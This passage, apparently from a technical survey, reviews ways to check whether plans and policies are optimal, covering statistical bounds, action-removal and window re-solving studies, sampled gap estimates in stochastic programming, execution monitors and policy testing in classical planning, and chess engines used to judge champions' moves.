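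- **Independent draws.** Each plan that a local search considers is a small change to the one before, so its final plan isn't the lowest of many independent draws.
- **Repeated results.** Separate runs often end at the same plan. *Statistical Inference with Large Combinatorial Problems* deletes the repeats before fitting the curve, but the remaining results are then no longer a plain random sample.
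- **An isolated optimum.** The curve assumes that plans become steadily rarer towards the optimum. A problem has only finitely many plans, and the best one may be much cheaper than anything the heuristic finds.

The altered tables in the team-division problem, each of which hides an exceptionally good division, show how large an error an isolated optimum can cause. An estimate based on fast heuristic runs is itself a fast test, so it would probably be about the same for altered and ordinary tables, and badly wrong for one of the two kinds.

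Derigs (1985), in *Using Confidence Limits for the Global Optimum in Combinatorial Optimization*, defines a statistical lower bound as a number that the optimum equals or exceeds with a chosen probability, such as 95%. One proposed use is to close cases in branch and bound. The result is then no longer a proof, and the expected number of errors grows with each case closed. If a planner closed 243 cases this way, each with 99% confidence, it would close about two of them wrongly on average. In 2015, Carling and Meng's *Confidence in heuristic solutions?* described research on statistical bounds as "almost dormant".

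### Small changes to the proposed plan

Testing plans similar to the proposed one is often more productive than sampling from all plans. If the stops on the ring road are numbered in order from 0 to 19, the 60 km tour visits 0, 3, 6, 9, 12, 15, 18, 1, 4 and so on. Reversing the stretch from 3 to 1 replaces the links 0–3 and 1–4 with 0–1 and 3–4, which saves 4 km. There are only 170 such reversals, so a checker can try them all and quickly prove that the plan isn't optimal.

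The type of change matters, though. Moving a single stop to another place in the tour never helps here. The van would pass each stop anyway on its way from the stop before it to the stop after it, so leaving it out saves no distance. A checker that tried only such moves would find no improvement to a tour three times the minimum length.

### Removing redundant actions

A plan may contain actions it doesn't need. *Finding Minimal Plan Reductions Using Classical Planning* (Salerno, Fuentetaja and Seipp, 2025) gives an example with four blocks on a table, where the goal is to have block B on block A. A mechanical arm picks up C, puts it on D, picks up B and puts it on A. Removing any one action makes the plan invalid. For example, without the second action, the arm is still holding C and can't pick up B. But the plan remains valid if the first two actions are removed together.

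A checker can quickly test whether a single action can be removed from a plan, but deciding whether some group of actions can be removed is NP-complete. Salerno and colleagues turn this question into a new planning problem, in which the planner goes through the original plan in order and either applies or skips each action. An optimal solution gives the lowest-cost valid plan that can be made by deleting actions from the original. The new problem is usually much easier to solve than the original one. In the test plans, a fast preliminary check showed that on average over 85% of the actions could not be removed.

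One study tested 700 plans from planners designed to find a single plan as fast as possible. On average, about 4% of the actions were redundant in plans from LAMA and BFWS, 12% in plans from Madagascar and almost 23% in plans from YAHSP3. For one type of problem, more than half of YAHSP3's actions were redundant. The best version of the study's method for removing redundant actions found the lowest-cost plan that deleting actions could produce for 683 of the 700 plans, within 30 minutes per plan.

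After this test, deleting actions can't improve the plan, but a plan with different actions may still be better. The order in which the checker removes redundant actions also matters. Suppose the goal is to turn on three lights. The plan turns on lights 1 and 2 with a joint switch, turns both off again, and then turns on all three separately. Deleting the on-and-off pair leaves three actions, none of them redundant, but the best reduction of the original plan has only two, the joint switch and the switch for light 3.

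### Re-solving parts of a plan

Another test is to take a short section of the plan, called a window, and look for a lower-cost way to get from the state at its start to the state needed at its end. *Continuing Plan Quality Optimisation* (Siddiqui and Haslum, 2015) describes BDPO2, a system that improves plans this way. It first works out which actions don't have to follow one another, so that it can bring related actions together in one window. It then gives the windows to other planners, combines the compatible improvements, and starts again with the new plan.

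They tested it on 182 large problems. The starting plans were the best that LAMA had found in an hour or the entries of another planner, IBaCoP2, in the 2014 International Planning Competition. The table shows how many of these plans each method improved within seven hours per problem:

| Method | Plans improved |
|---|---|
| Re-solving windows (BDPO2) | 147 |
| Searching among states near the plan, and removing redundant actions | 133 |
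| Searching the whole problem for a plan below the current cost | 66 |
| Beam-stack search, which limits its use of memory | 14 |

Most of the starting plans were therefore not optimal. The search near the plan made about 95% of its improvements within ten minutes, so a checker with little time could use it as a first test.

The experiment also showed that a planner may stop improving its plan long before the plan is optimal. Between one and seven hours into its run, LAMA improved its plans for 21.3% of the problems it had solved. For another 51.6%, LAMA found no better plan in that time, but other methods did.

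No method improved the other 18 starting plans. Lower bounds proved three of them optimal, but it is unknown whether the other 15 are. The best results came from searching near the plan and then re-solving windows. On the remaining 164 problems, this combination matched the best known plan 66% of the time, but only 4% of its plans were known to be optimal.

Checking windows also fails when the waste is spread over the whole plan. In two types of problem, the smallest part that could be improved was often nearly the entire plan. Siddiqui and Haslum gave their planners an average of about 18 seconds per window, which was not enough time for parts that large.

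### Plans with uncertain outcomes

If a plan's cost depends on demand or the weather, the checker may be unable to calculate even the plan's average cost exactly. It can still use sampling to estimate both that average and the optimality gap.

Suppose a firm must book vans a day ahead at £100 each. It needs two vans on a quiet day and six on a busy day, and the two kinds of day are equally likely. Any extra van booked on the day costs £180. Booking six in advance always costs £600. Booking two costs £200 on a quiet day and £920 on a busy one. The average is £560, the lowest for any advance booking. The planner proposes six, so its plan's optimality gap is £40.

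A checker can estimate the gap by sampling days and working out which booking would have been cheapest for the sample. With samples of two days, there are three possibilities:

- Both days are quiet (probability 1/4). The best booking is two vans, at £200 a day.
- Both are busy (1/4). The best booking is six, at £600 a day.
- There is one of each (1/2). The best booking is two, at £560 a day.

The average of these minimum costs is £480, which is below the true minimum of £560. This always happens, because the best booking for a sample costs no more on that sample than any fixed booking does. If *f*(*x*, *ξ*) is the cost of plan *x* in outcome *ξ*, and E means the average over all outcomes, then for a sample of *n* outcomes

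E[min over *x* of (1/*n*) Σ *f*(*x*, *ξᵢ*)] ≤ min over *x* of E[*f*(*x*, *ξ*)].

*Monte Carlo bounding techniques for determining solution quality in stochastic programs* (Mak, Morton and Wood, 1999) proves this and shows that the bound never gets worse on average as the sample grows. In the van example, the average bound is £400 with one sampled day, £480 with two, £505 with four and about £558 with a hundred.

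Their procedure gives a confidence interval for the gap of any proposed plan:

1. Draw 30 independent batches of outcomes.
2. For each batch, calculate the average cost of the proposed plan and subtract the lowest average that any plan achieves on that batch.
3. Average the 30 differences and add a margin for sampling error, about 1.7 times their standard deviation divided by √30.

With about 95% confidence, the true gap is between zero and the result. Using the same outcomes for both costs in step 2 removes much of the random variation in the estimated gap, because an expensive batch raises both costs and so changes their difference less. Mak and colleagues would have needed 17 to 4,100 times as many outcomes to get equally narrow intervals from separate samples.

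They tested the procedure on four problems. The limits on the gap are percentages of the plan's cost, and the times are for 1990s computers:

| Problem | Outcomes per batch | Limit on the gap | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positioning vehicles | 25 | 0.2% | 1.2 minutes |
| Expanding electricity capacity | 25 | 0.08% | 9.5 minutes |
| Running a freight fleet | 25 | 0.07% | 37 minutes |
| Expanding a telephone network | 1,000 | 8% | 44 hours |

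The vehicle problem has about 4.5 × 10²⁵ possible outcomes, yet a sample of 750 was enough to show that the plan was nearly optimal. The network problem was harder, and its limit of 8% could reflect either a suboptimal plan or a loose bound.

Checking took more work than planning in these tests. Each proposed plan came from one optimisation problem, while the check solved 30 problems of half the size. The procedure therefore suits a checker that can solve small versions of the planner's problem, perhaps on several computers at once. If the checker can't solve them exactly, it can use a lower bound for each batch, which gives a wider interval. *Assessing Solution Quality in Stochastic Programs* (Bayraksan and Morton, 2005) presents a version that solves only one problem, but with small samples its intervals may miss the true gap too often.

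The checker should draw its outcomes after receiving the plan. Otherwise the planner could fit the plan to those outcomes, and the gap would look too small.

Bayraksan and Morton (2009), in *Assessing Solution Quality*, point out that such results show only that the plan is close to optimal, and have some chance of being wrong. The confidence level doesn't cover errors in the assumed probabilities. For example, if 60% of days were busy, booking two vans would cost £632 on average, and the planner's proposal of six would be optimal.

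### What would a clairvoyant pay?

A planner often learns something between decisions, and then it needs a policy, a rule that chooses an action in every state, instead of a fixed plan. *Assessing Policy Quality in Multi-stage Stochastic Programming* (Chiralaksanakul and Morton, 2003) extends the sampled interval to policies. But the samples can branch at every stage, so 25 sampled outcomes at each of five stages produce almost 10 million possible futures to plan for together.

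*Information Relaxations and Duality in Stochastic Dynamic Programs* (Brown, Smith and Sun, 2010) drops the rule that decisions may use only the information available at the time. The checker simulates futures and finds the lowest-cost plan for each, as if that future were known in advance. No real policy can do better on average than plans made with this foresight, so their average cost is a lower bound on the average cost of any real policy.

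In the van example, a clairvoyant books two vans before a quiet day and six before a busy one, at an average cost of £400. Without foresight, the lowest possible average cost is £560, so even an optimal plan would seem to waste £160. *Approximations to stochastic dynamic programs via information relaxation duality* (Balseiro and Brown, 2019) describes this as a common limitation, because perfect information is quite valuable in many problems.

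A penalty for using foresight can raise the bound. Suppose the clairvoyant pays a surcharge on each van booked for a busy day and receives an equal refund on each van booked for a quiet day. A firm that must book before it knows the kind of day gains and loses equally, so its average cost doesn't change. The clairvoyant books more vans for busy days and loses money:

| Surcharge or refund per van | Quiet day | Busy day | Lower bound |
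|---|---|---|---|
| £0 | £200 | £600 | £400 |
| £40 | £120 | £840 | £480 |
| £80 | £40 | £1,080 | £560 |

At £80, foresight no longer helps and the bound is exact. Brown and colleagues prove that an ideal penalty always exists, but finding it can be as hard as finding the best policy. In practice, the penalty comes from an approximation of future costs. *Information relaxations, duality, and convex stochastic dynamic programs* (Brown and Smith, 2014) uses linear approximations, which keep the clairvoyant's problem convex and free of uncertainty when the original problem is convex.

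The checker doesn't have to trust a penalty supplied by the planner, as long as it confirms that the penalty averages zero for every policy without foresight. If that condition holds, a poor choice of penalty only weakens the bound, as with the surcharges in the robot auction.

For each simulated future, the checker solves a problem with no uncertainty, then runs the proposed policy on the same futures to estimate its cost. The checker may need hundreds of futures, but each problem is much smaller than one that must find a single plan for a whole batch of them. This measures the policy's average cost, so testing a learned policy's individual decisions requires other methods.

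### Comparison with an earlier planner

Checkers often have no bound and compare a planner with something simpler. *Benchmarking & Information Relaxation*, a set of lecture notes by Jiang, El Shar and Lai (2018), suggests testing a method on a problem small enough to solve exactly. If the method achieves 90% of the optimum there, one can hope for a similar result on the real problem, but nothing guarantees it.

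In industry, the usual comparison is with the planner already in use. The program-writing system AlphaEvolve, for example, produced a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres. If a machine runs out of memory while it still has spare processor capacity, that capacity is stranded because no new job can use it. The rule ranks the available machines for each job to reduce stranding. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the rule had been in use for over a year and recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.

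There is good evidence that the new rule is an improvement. Google tested it in a simulator on recent workloads that AlphaEvolve hadn't used, and measurements after deployment confirmed the gain. But the new rule was compared only with the old one, so the results don't show how much it still wastes. The old rule must have wasted at least 0.7% of the resources. If it wasted 1%, the new rule wastes 0.3%, and if it wasted 10%, the new rule still wastes 9.3%.

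No rule can recover more than the total amount still stranded, so that total would limit any further gain, but the announcement doesn't include it. A scheduler that knew which jobs would arrive next could provide a tighter limit.

A large gain may also mean that the earlier planner was poor. Google DeepMind (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve reduced write amplification in Spanner, Google's database, by 20%. Write amplification is the ratio of data written to storage to data in the original request. This gain is much larger than the new scheduling rule's 0.7%, but it doesn't show that the new Spanner rule is closer to optimal.

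Even the best known solution may be a weak standard. When Google DeepMind applied AlphaEvolve to more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. In those 20%, a solution that only matched the earlier record would have fallen short of the optimum.

The comparison should also give each planner the same resources. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared systems that evolve programs with two simpler methods. One asks a language model for many independent programs and keeps the best. The other asks for a set of programs, tests them, and shows the model some that ran successfully before asking for more. With equal budgets, at least one simple method matched or beat the specialised system in every setting. A checker with enough resources should therefore run a simple method on the same problem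 with the same budget, as well as comparing the new planner with the old one.

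## Can a monitor check single decisions while a plan is carried out?

A monitor works during execution and often doesn't need to judge a whole plan. For example, if the van is at the depot and the planner proposes sending it to the bridge, the monitor has to approve or reject only that move. With a learned policy, there may be no whole plan to inspect, because the policy doesn't choose an action for a state until it reaches that state.

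An action is optimal in a state if at least one optimal plan from that state begins with it. Write *h*\*(*s*) for the lowest cost of reaching the goal from state *s*. If an action costs *c* and leads to state *s*′, its excess is

*c* + *h*\*(*s*′) − *h*\*(*s*).

The excess is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the action is optimal. In the road example, the shortest distance to the shop is 8 from the depot, 6 from the bridge and 5 from the mill. Driving from the depot to the bridge has an excess of 2 + 6 − 8 = 0, and driving to the mill has an excess of 4 + 5 − 8 = 1.

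If we add up the excesses along a plan, the intermediate distances cancel and the total is the plan's optimality gap. Checking single decisions can therefore show where a plan adds unnecessary length, as well as how much. The route by the mill alone is 1 longer than the optimal route, and all of that difference comes from the first move.

Zero-cost actions are an exception. With them, a policy can choose an optimal action in every state and still never reach the goal, as *Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, 2022) points out. Suppose a free ferry links two towns that are equally far from the goal. Taking the ferry can begin an optimal plan from either town, but a policy that always takes it goes back and forth forever.

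### Is one action easier to judge than a plan?

In the worst case, checking whether a single decision is optimal is as hard as planning itself. *Is This a Good Decision?* (Eisenhut, Fišer and colleagues, 2025) proved that deciding whether an action is optimal is PSPACE-complete, as planning is.

The reason is that we could use a method for judging a single choice to determine whether a planning problem has any plan, which is also a PSPACE-complete question. Suppose we add a new starting state with two available actions. One has zero cost and leads to the problem's original initial state. The other leads straight to the goal but costs more than any plan without repeated states could. The zero-cost action is optimal exactly when the original problem has a plan, so a fast way to judge that choice would also be a fast way to determine whether a plan exists. With *n* facts there are 2ⁿ states,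 so a cost of 2ⁿ times the highest action cost, plus 1, is high enough. This number is short enough to write down in binary.

The expensive door also guarantees that a valid plan exists, so already having one doesn't make the monitor's task easier.

### One search instead of two

The obvious way to check an action is to run A\* twice, once from the current state and once from the state after the action, and compare the costs. Eisenhut and colleagues designed a version of A\* that needs only one search. It tags the state after the action and every state whose lowest-cost known path begins with that action. If two paths to a state have the same cost, the one that begins with the action takes precedence. The action is optimal if the first goal state the search selects has a tag. The search can stop sooner if all the states still waiting to be expanded have tags, or if none do.

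Suppose the monitor checks the move from the depot to the bridge, without using a heuristic. The bridge starts with a tag. From the depot, the search reaches the mill at distance 4, without a tag. From the bridge, it reaches the mill at distance 3 and the shop at distance 9, so both get tags. Every waiting place now has a tag, and the search can approve the move without finding the shortest route to the shop. If the monitor checks the move to the mill instead, the mill starts with the tag and loses it when the search finds the shorter path over the bridge. No tags remain, so the move is not optimal.

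The researchers took 1,589 tasks from planning competitions and picked two random actions in the initial state of each, which gave 3,178 decisions to check. Each method had 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory per decision. The table shows how many decisions each method settled with three admissible heuristics:

| Heuristic | Two searches, current state first | Two searches, next state first | One tagged search |
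|---|---|---|---|
| LM-cut | 1,507 | 1,528 | 1,640 |
| Cartesian abstractions | 1,559 | 1,572 | 1,648 |
| Merge-and-shrink | 1,541 | 1,545 | 1,616 |

Another method ran two searches in parallel while the planner LAMA looked for good plans to compare against. This method had three times the resources, but it beat the tagged search only with merge-and-shrink, by 1,622 to 1,616.

With LM-cut, the tagged search settled 106 of the 3,178 decisions in under a tenth of a second, while an ordinary A\* search for an optimal plan took at least a minute or failed. Checking an action was rarely harder than planning in these tests. But about half of the decisions remained unsettled after 30 minutes, so a monitor can't count on an answer. All the decisions came from initial states, and checks later in a run may be easier because less of the task remains.

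### Testing a learned policy

A learned policy may have to act in millions of states, too many to run a search from each. Policy testing looks for states where the policy does badly. Steinmetz and colleagues call a state a bug if running the policy from it has a higher cost than necessary, or fails to reach the goal when a plan exists. The policy's action in that state may still be optimal, since the mistake can come later in the run.

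To confirm a bug, the tester has to show that a better plan was possible, which a lower bound can't do. Steinmetz and colleagues also considered comparing the state with a second one, using upper and lower bounds on the optimal cost of each. They proved that this adds nothing, because whenever such a comparison confirms a bug, the upper bound for the first state is already below the policy's cost.

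A tester can detect wasted actions by comparing two states whose optimal plan lengths are related in a known way. Suppose a van has two parcels on board in the first state, and the second state is identical except that one parcel has already arrived. Removing the action that unloads that parcel turns any plan for the first state into a plan for the second that is one action shorter. If the policy takes 12 actions from the first state and 14 from the second, then some plan from the second state takes at most 11, so the policy wastes at least 3 actions there. The tester can work this out without finding the optimal plan length for either state.

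If the optimal cost from state *t* is lower than the optimal cost from state *s* by at least *D*, and the policy's run costs *C*ₛ from *s* but more than *C*ₛ − *D* from *t*, then *t* is a bug. *D* can be negative. If adding an obstacle raises the optimal cost by at most 2, then *D* = −2, and a policy whose run costs 5 more with the obstacle handles it suboptimally.

Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, showed how a program can calculate such differences. The program divides the problem's variables into groups, compares the two states group by group, and adds up the results. Whenever the policy reaches the goal, the cost of its run is an upper bound on the optimal cost from the starting state, and the program uses the comparisons to derive bounds for other states.

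They tested neural-network policies that could already solve each task from its initial state, starting them from other states that random walks had reached. The table gives the share of those states that each method confirmed as bugs:

| Type of task | States tested | Comparison alone | Comparison and short searches | A\* | Comparison, short searches and a plan improver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
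| Satellite | 740 | 52.7% | 53.1% | 53.0% | 58.1% |
| Transport | 2,797 | 27.5% | 29.3% | 34.4% | 35.4% |
| Gripper | 1,966 | 32.9% | 84.0% | 83.8% | 84.1% |
| Storage | 1,170 | 3.8% | 23.2% | 32.6% | 32.6% |

On the Satellite tasks, comparing states found almost as many bugs as A\*, which had up to 30 minutes per state. On the Storage tasks, comparing states found very few. The comparison can't detect waste if the policy is equally wasteful in both states, so a state that passes may still be a bug.

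In Gripper, reaching the goal was weak evidence that the policy acted optimally. The policy solved all 35 tasks from their initial states, but it took unnecessary actions from at least 84% of the states tested.

*Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing* (Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann, 2026) compares a policy with earlier versions of it saved during training. If an earlier version does better from some state, that state counts as a bug. An earlier version that never reaches the goal can still help if it handles part of the task better, because the method can switch between versions during a run. The method worked about as well as the best existing tests, and combining it with them worked better.

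A bug shows that the policy makes a mistake somewhere in its run, but not where. Eisenhut and colleagues suggest finding the mistake by using the tagged search on each action in the run. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for safety. It works backwards through a run that ended in danger and looks for decisions that led from a state where the danger was avoidable to one where it might have been unavoidable.

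### When the world differs from the prediction

An optimal plan can become suboptimal while it is being carried out, for example because a price changes or a road closes. Replanning after every surprise is often unnecessary, because many surprises don't affect whether the plan is optimal. *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution* (Fritz and McIlraith, 2007) describes a planner that stores the reasons why its plan was the best, so that the monitor can check whether they still hold.

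When A\* finishes, it has a list of partial plans it never completed, each valued at its cost so far plus an admissible estimate of the remaining cost. The planner keeps this list and adds the actions that were impossible at the time, since they may become possible. Every alternative plan begins with an entry on the extended list. If no possible entry has a value below the plan's cost, the plan is optimal.

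The planner stores each value as a formula in terms of the facts at the current step. When the world differs from the prediction, the monitor recalculates only the formulas that contain a changed fact.

Suppose a buyer needs 4 crates. Going to market 1 costs 10 for driving and 5 per crate, and going to market 2 costs 20 for driving and 3 per crate. The planner chooses market 1 because the total is 30 rather than 32. If the order rises to 6 crates, the formulas for these totals give 40 and 38, so the monitor calls for a new plan. Driving to a third market costs 50, so the planner never looked at the price per crate there. That price appears in none of the formulas, and the monitor can ignore changes in it.

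Fritz and McIlraith tested this on shopping problems of the same kind. They changed one fact or number at a time, which gave 2,574 cases, and compared the monitor with replanning from scratch. The monitor was on average 209 times faster and was slower in only 8 cases. It had to recheck only 1.18% of the action preconditions that replanning evaluated. On a set of scheduling problems, the monitor was about 140 times faster.

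| Monitor's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| Plan still optimal | 1,785 |
| Plan no longer valid | 105 |
| Plan may be suboptimal, and replanning found a better one | 344 |
| Plan may be suboptimal, but replanning found it was still optimal | 340 |

The monitor never approved a suboptimal plan, which the method's design guarantees if the monitor knows the true state. But half of its warnings about cost were unnecessary, because a partial plan can look better than the current plan and then turn out to be a dead end or cost more than estimated. The monitor can't rule this out without searching further, so it replans. Replanning after a warning was necessary in 789 cases (31%), and the average speed-up doesn't include the time spent on it.

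The method also needs a cooperative planner, because the stored list can be as large as the planner's search. If the planner left out a good alternative, the monitor would never consider it. A monitor that doesn't trust the planner would have to check that the list covers every possible action at each branching point and that the estimates are admissible.

The stored formulas can also guide a monitor with few sensors, since they show which facts are worth observing. In a workshop version of the paper, Fritz and McIlraith explain that the monitor may have to infer the true state by finding a sequence of unseen events that would explain its observations. Finding that sequence is itself a planning problem.

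### Watching another agent's actions

Sometimes a monitor sees only what the other agent does. For example, one firm pays another to deliver a box and watches its trucks. Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi (2020), in *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments*, combine two signs of waste:

- **Distance.** A heuristic's estimate of the distance to the goal rises after the action.
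- **Landmarks.** A landmark is a fact that must be true at some point in every valid plan. A box that has to cross the sea by air must at some point be in a plane. The monitor lists the actions that use or achieve the nearest landmarks and checks whether the observed action is among them.

The method flags an action as suboptimal only if the estimated distance rises and the action is not on the list. For example, if a truck loads the box and then unloads it in the same place, the estimated distance rises and no landmark is closer.

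They tested eight types of task, using plans in which they had marked the wasteful actions by hand. Precision is the share of flagged actions that really were wasteful, and recall is the share of wasteful actions that the method flagged. With landmarks alone, precision ranged from 1.4% to 41.4%, so most warnings were false. The combined method did much better. These results are for one widely used heuristic, called Fast-Forward:

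| Type of task | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Moving through a grid with locked cells | 100% | 100% |
| Driving trucks | 100% | 94.4% |
| Logistics | 100% | 91.3% |
| Ferry | 88% | 78.5% |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 80% | 57.1% |
| Satellite | 87.5% | 46.6% |

The Sokoban figures need some caution. The combined method flags an action only if both signs are present, so its recall should never exceed that of the distance sign alone. But the reported recall for the distance sign was only 14.3%.

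Unlike Fritz and McIlraith's monitor, this one can both flag good actions and miss bad ones. An optimal plan may have to move away from the goal for a while, such as when a box blocks the way, so the estimate rises even though the action is good. On the Satellite tasks, the estimates often failed to rise when the agent did something useless. The method also assumes that every action costs the same and that the monitor can observe all of them.

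Single warnings are unreliable, so Pereira and colleagues let the monitor tolerate some of them. With a tolerance of 30%, an agent that takes nine actions can have two flagged without the monitor reporting that the agent has abandoned the goal. The agent may have a good reason for a detour, such as a second delivery for someone else.

### Errors in the cost model

If the planner and the monitor use the same wrong costs, they make the same mistake. Suppose roadworks have raised the cost of the road from the bridge to the mill from 1 to 3, but both still use 1. The monitor approves the drive to the bridge, although the best route that way now costs 9, no better than going straight to the mill, and the planned route costs 10.

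The monitor can detect some of these errors during execution by comparing each action's actual cost with the cost the model predicted. However, it can check only the actions the van takes. If a new bypass cuts the cost of driving from the depot to the mill from 4 to 2, the best route costs 7. But if the van always goes by the bridge, its route will still cost 8, as the model predicted, and the monitor won't detect the error.

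When the monitor knows roughly how large the errors are, it may be able to approve a single decision even though it can't approve the whole plan. Suppose any road may cost up to 10% more or less than the table lists. The planned route and the route straight to the mill both end with the road from the mill to the shop, so an error there affects both equally. Getting to the mill costs at most 3.3 by the bridge and at least 3.6 directly, so driving to the bridge is optimal for any errors within this range.

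The monitor cannot yet confirm the next decision, because from the bridge, going by the mill could cost as much as 6.6 and the direct road to the shop could cost as little as 6.3. It can approve the first move now and check the second when the van reaches the bridge, since better information may be available by then.

### When is a check worth its cost?

Checking also takes money or time, such as a fee for traffic data or the time of a drone sent ahead. In *Approximately Optimal Monitoring of Plan Preconditions*, Boutilier argues that a monitor should check a condition only if the expected benefit outweighs the money or time spent. If the check is always right, the expected benefit is the probability that the condition has failed, multiplied by the saving from knowing this in advance.

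Suppose a road takes 20 minutes if it is clear and 60 if it is blocked, and a detour takes 35. The road is blocked one time in ten. Without a report, the van should take the road, which takes 24 minutes on average. A perfect report would save 25 minutes one time in ten, or 2.5 minutes on average.

Real reports can be wrong. If they are wrong 10% of the time, then after a report of a blockage there is a 50% chance that the road is blocked. The van should then take the detour, and the report is worth only 0.9 minutes. If reports are wrong 20% of the time, the chance of a blockage after such a report is about 31%. The road would then take about 32 minutes on average, which is still faster than the detour. The report is worth nothing in this case because the van should take the road anyway.

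Checking early may leave more alternatives open, but a traffic jam can clear before the van gets there. If the last junction before the jam still offers a good detour, the monitor can wait to check until the van reaches that junction.

Calculating the best times to check every condition is hard. Boutilier found that even plans with three steps and three conditions were very difficult for the best methods then available. The proposed shortcut works out a checking schedule for each condition separately and then combines the schedules. This makes plans with hundreds of steps manageable but does not guarantee the best result.

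### Deadlines and undetermined verdicts

Fritz and McIlraith developed their method partly for robot football, where the robots observe the field about ten times a second and must decide each time whether to keep to their plan. The hybrid solver for electricity grids could pass any doubtful plan to an exact solver, but a monitor with only a tenth of a second usually can't, so it needs a rule for what to do if time runs out before it finishes checking.

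Stopping to replan is a poor general rule, because an undetermined verdict is weak evidence of waste and replanning may miss the deadline. A monitor can often do better by using information from the unfinished search. In A\*, the lowest total among the waiting states is a lower bound on the optimal cost. If the rest of the current plan costs 30 and the bound has reached 27, continuing wastes at most 3. If the delay from finishing the check would add 5 to the cost, the van should carry on, whatever the check would have found.

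A monitor can limit the waste from an action that can be undone, even without a search. The van can return to where it was and follow the best plan from there, so a move wastes at most its own cost plus the cost of undoing it. If each of these is 1, approving the move unchecked wastes at most 2, although twenty such moves could waste 40. A monitor with little time should therefore check actions that are costly or impossible to undo, such as driving onto a motorway with no exit for 40 km.

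The monitor can also check safety before optimality. Jain and colleagues found that deciding whether a policy can still avoid a specified danger was often quick in their tests, unlike testing whether its costs are optimal. A monitor may therefore have time to confirm that an action leaves a safe way to continue, even if it can't find out before the deadline whether a lower-cost action was available. If the action fails this check, the monitor needs a safe alternative, which the planner can prepare before execution starts.

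## How well does a weaker judge recognise a stronger player's mistakes?

A checker with no certificate, no lower bound and no time to search for a better plan has to rely on its own judgement, and it can accept a suboptimal plan or reject an optimal one. Chess is useful for studying such judges because a program can score every move a player makes, and stronger programs can later rescore the same moves.

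### Ranking the world chess champions

Guid and Bratko (2006), in *Computers choose*, used the chess program Crafty to compare 14 world champions. Crafty evaluated more than 37,000 positions from championship matches, looking 12 plies ahead (six moves by each player). A champion's score was the average difference, in pawns, between Crafty's evaluations of its own preferred move and the move the champion played. This resembles the average excess of a plan's actions, except that Crafty's estimates replace the true values. José Raúl Capablanca, champion in the 1920s, had the best (lowest) score.

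Crafty, the program used to judge the champions' moves, had a rating of about 2620, lower than the ratings of many of the champions. Riis (2006), in *Computer analysis of world champions*, objected that the method measured how much each champion played like Crafty. By that standard, Crafty would come first, and a much better program would lose marks wherever it found a better move. In Riis's examples, Crafty marked down a winning rook capture by Bobby Fischer by 0.41 pawns and a crushing bishop move by Garry Kasparov by more than two pawns. It did not include Kasparov's move among its 20 best.

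Guid and Bratko answered the general criticism with a simple model, which ChessBase published alongside Riis's article. Suppose each position has one best move and ten inferior ones. A player finds the best move with probability *p* and the judge finds it with probability *q*. When either makes a mistake, all ten inferior moves are equally likely, and the two make their mistakes independently. The judge then agrees with the player's move with probability

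*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)/10.

The first term covers positions where both find the best move, and the second covers those where both choose the same inferior one. For a judge that finds the best move 70% of the time, the formula gives these results:

| Player | Best moves played | Judge agrees | Judge's objections that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 63.3% | 74% |
| B | 80% | 56.6% | 55% |
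| C | 70% | 49.9% | 42% |

The judge ranks the players correctly, although it is weaker than A and B and its percentages are far too low. In this model, any judge that does better than random choice gets the ranking right if it sees enough positions. A weak judge needs more positions because its own errors make the players look more alike. This judge needs about four times as many as a perfect one to tell A and B apart equally reliably.

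The last column shows why the same judge is unreliable on single moves. When it objects to one of A's moves, that move is the best one 74% of the time. A larger share of the judge's objections are wrong when the player is stronger, because the player makes fewer real mistakes while the judge still wrongly objects to just as many good moves.

The model assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent of the players'. If player C were a copy of the judge, the two would agree on every move and C would come first with 100%. Riis is therefore right about Crafty ranking itself first. A judge that makes the same mistakes as a planner can get even the ranking wrong, however many plans it checks.

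### What changed with a stronger judge?

Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008) repeated the analysis with Crafty searching to every depth from 2 to 12 plies. If the ranking had depended on Crafty's strength, it should have changed as the search deepened. *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* reports that the players with the most distinctive scores kept their places even at very shallow depths. Capablanca stayed at the top, and Max Euwe and Wilhelm Steinitz stayed near the bottom. In 100 random samples of 500 positions per player, Capablanca had the best score in 95% of the combinations of sample and depth.

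Three stronger programs, Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3, also ranked Capablanca ahead of the other champions as a group, and Euwe and Steinitz behind them. Guid and Bratko (2011) conclude that for any two players, either all the programs rate the same one as clearly stronger or all rate the two as similar.

The order of players with similar scores was less stable. Crafty ranked Anatoly Karpov above Kasparov at every depth, while Rybka 3 ranked Kasparov above Karpov. Rybka 3 also rated Fischer much more favourably than Crafty did. The scores also differed considerably between programs, so an average loss of, say, 0.13 pawns per move doesn't measure how far a player was from perfect play.

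*Chess Performance Benchmarking*, by Regan, Haworth and Di Fatta, is more sceptical and considers only the rankings of the players at the extremes reasonably well established. It notes that the scores measure differences from an engine rather than errors, and that a player who avoids complications scores better than one who seeks them, because quiet positions offer fewer chances to go wrong. Capablanca's positions were simpler than average. When Guid and Bratko estimated how the champions would have done in equally complex positions, Vladimir Kramnik came first.

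Karpov's games at a tournament in Montreal in 1979 show how much a player's rate of agreement with a chess engine depends on the positions. Karpov shared first place, yet agreed with the engine Rybka 3 on only 49.9% of moves, the lowest figure among the ten players. The average in recent world championship events was 57.5%. Regan and colleagues used a model that accounts for how close the alternatives were in each position. It predicted that a player of world championship standard would agree with Rybka 3 on 51.1% of moves in Karpov's positions, so Karpov had faced harder choices.

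Someone comparing two planners can avoid this problem by giving both the same tasks. A weak judge may then identify the better planner from a few hundred plans, even if it can't tell whether any one plan is optimal.

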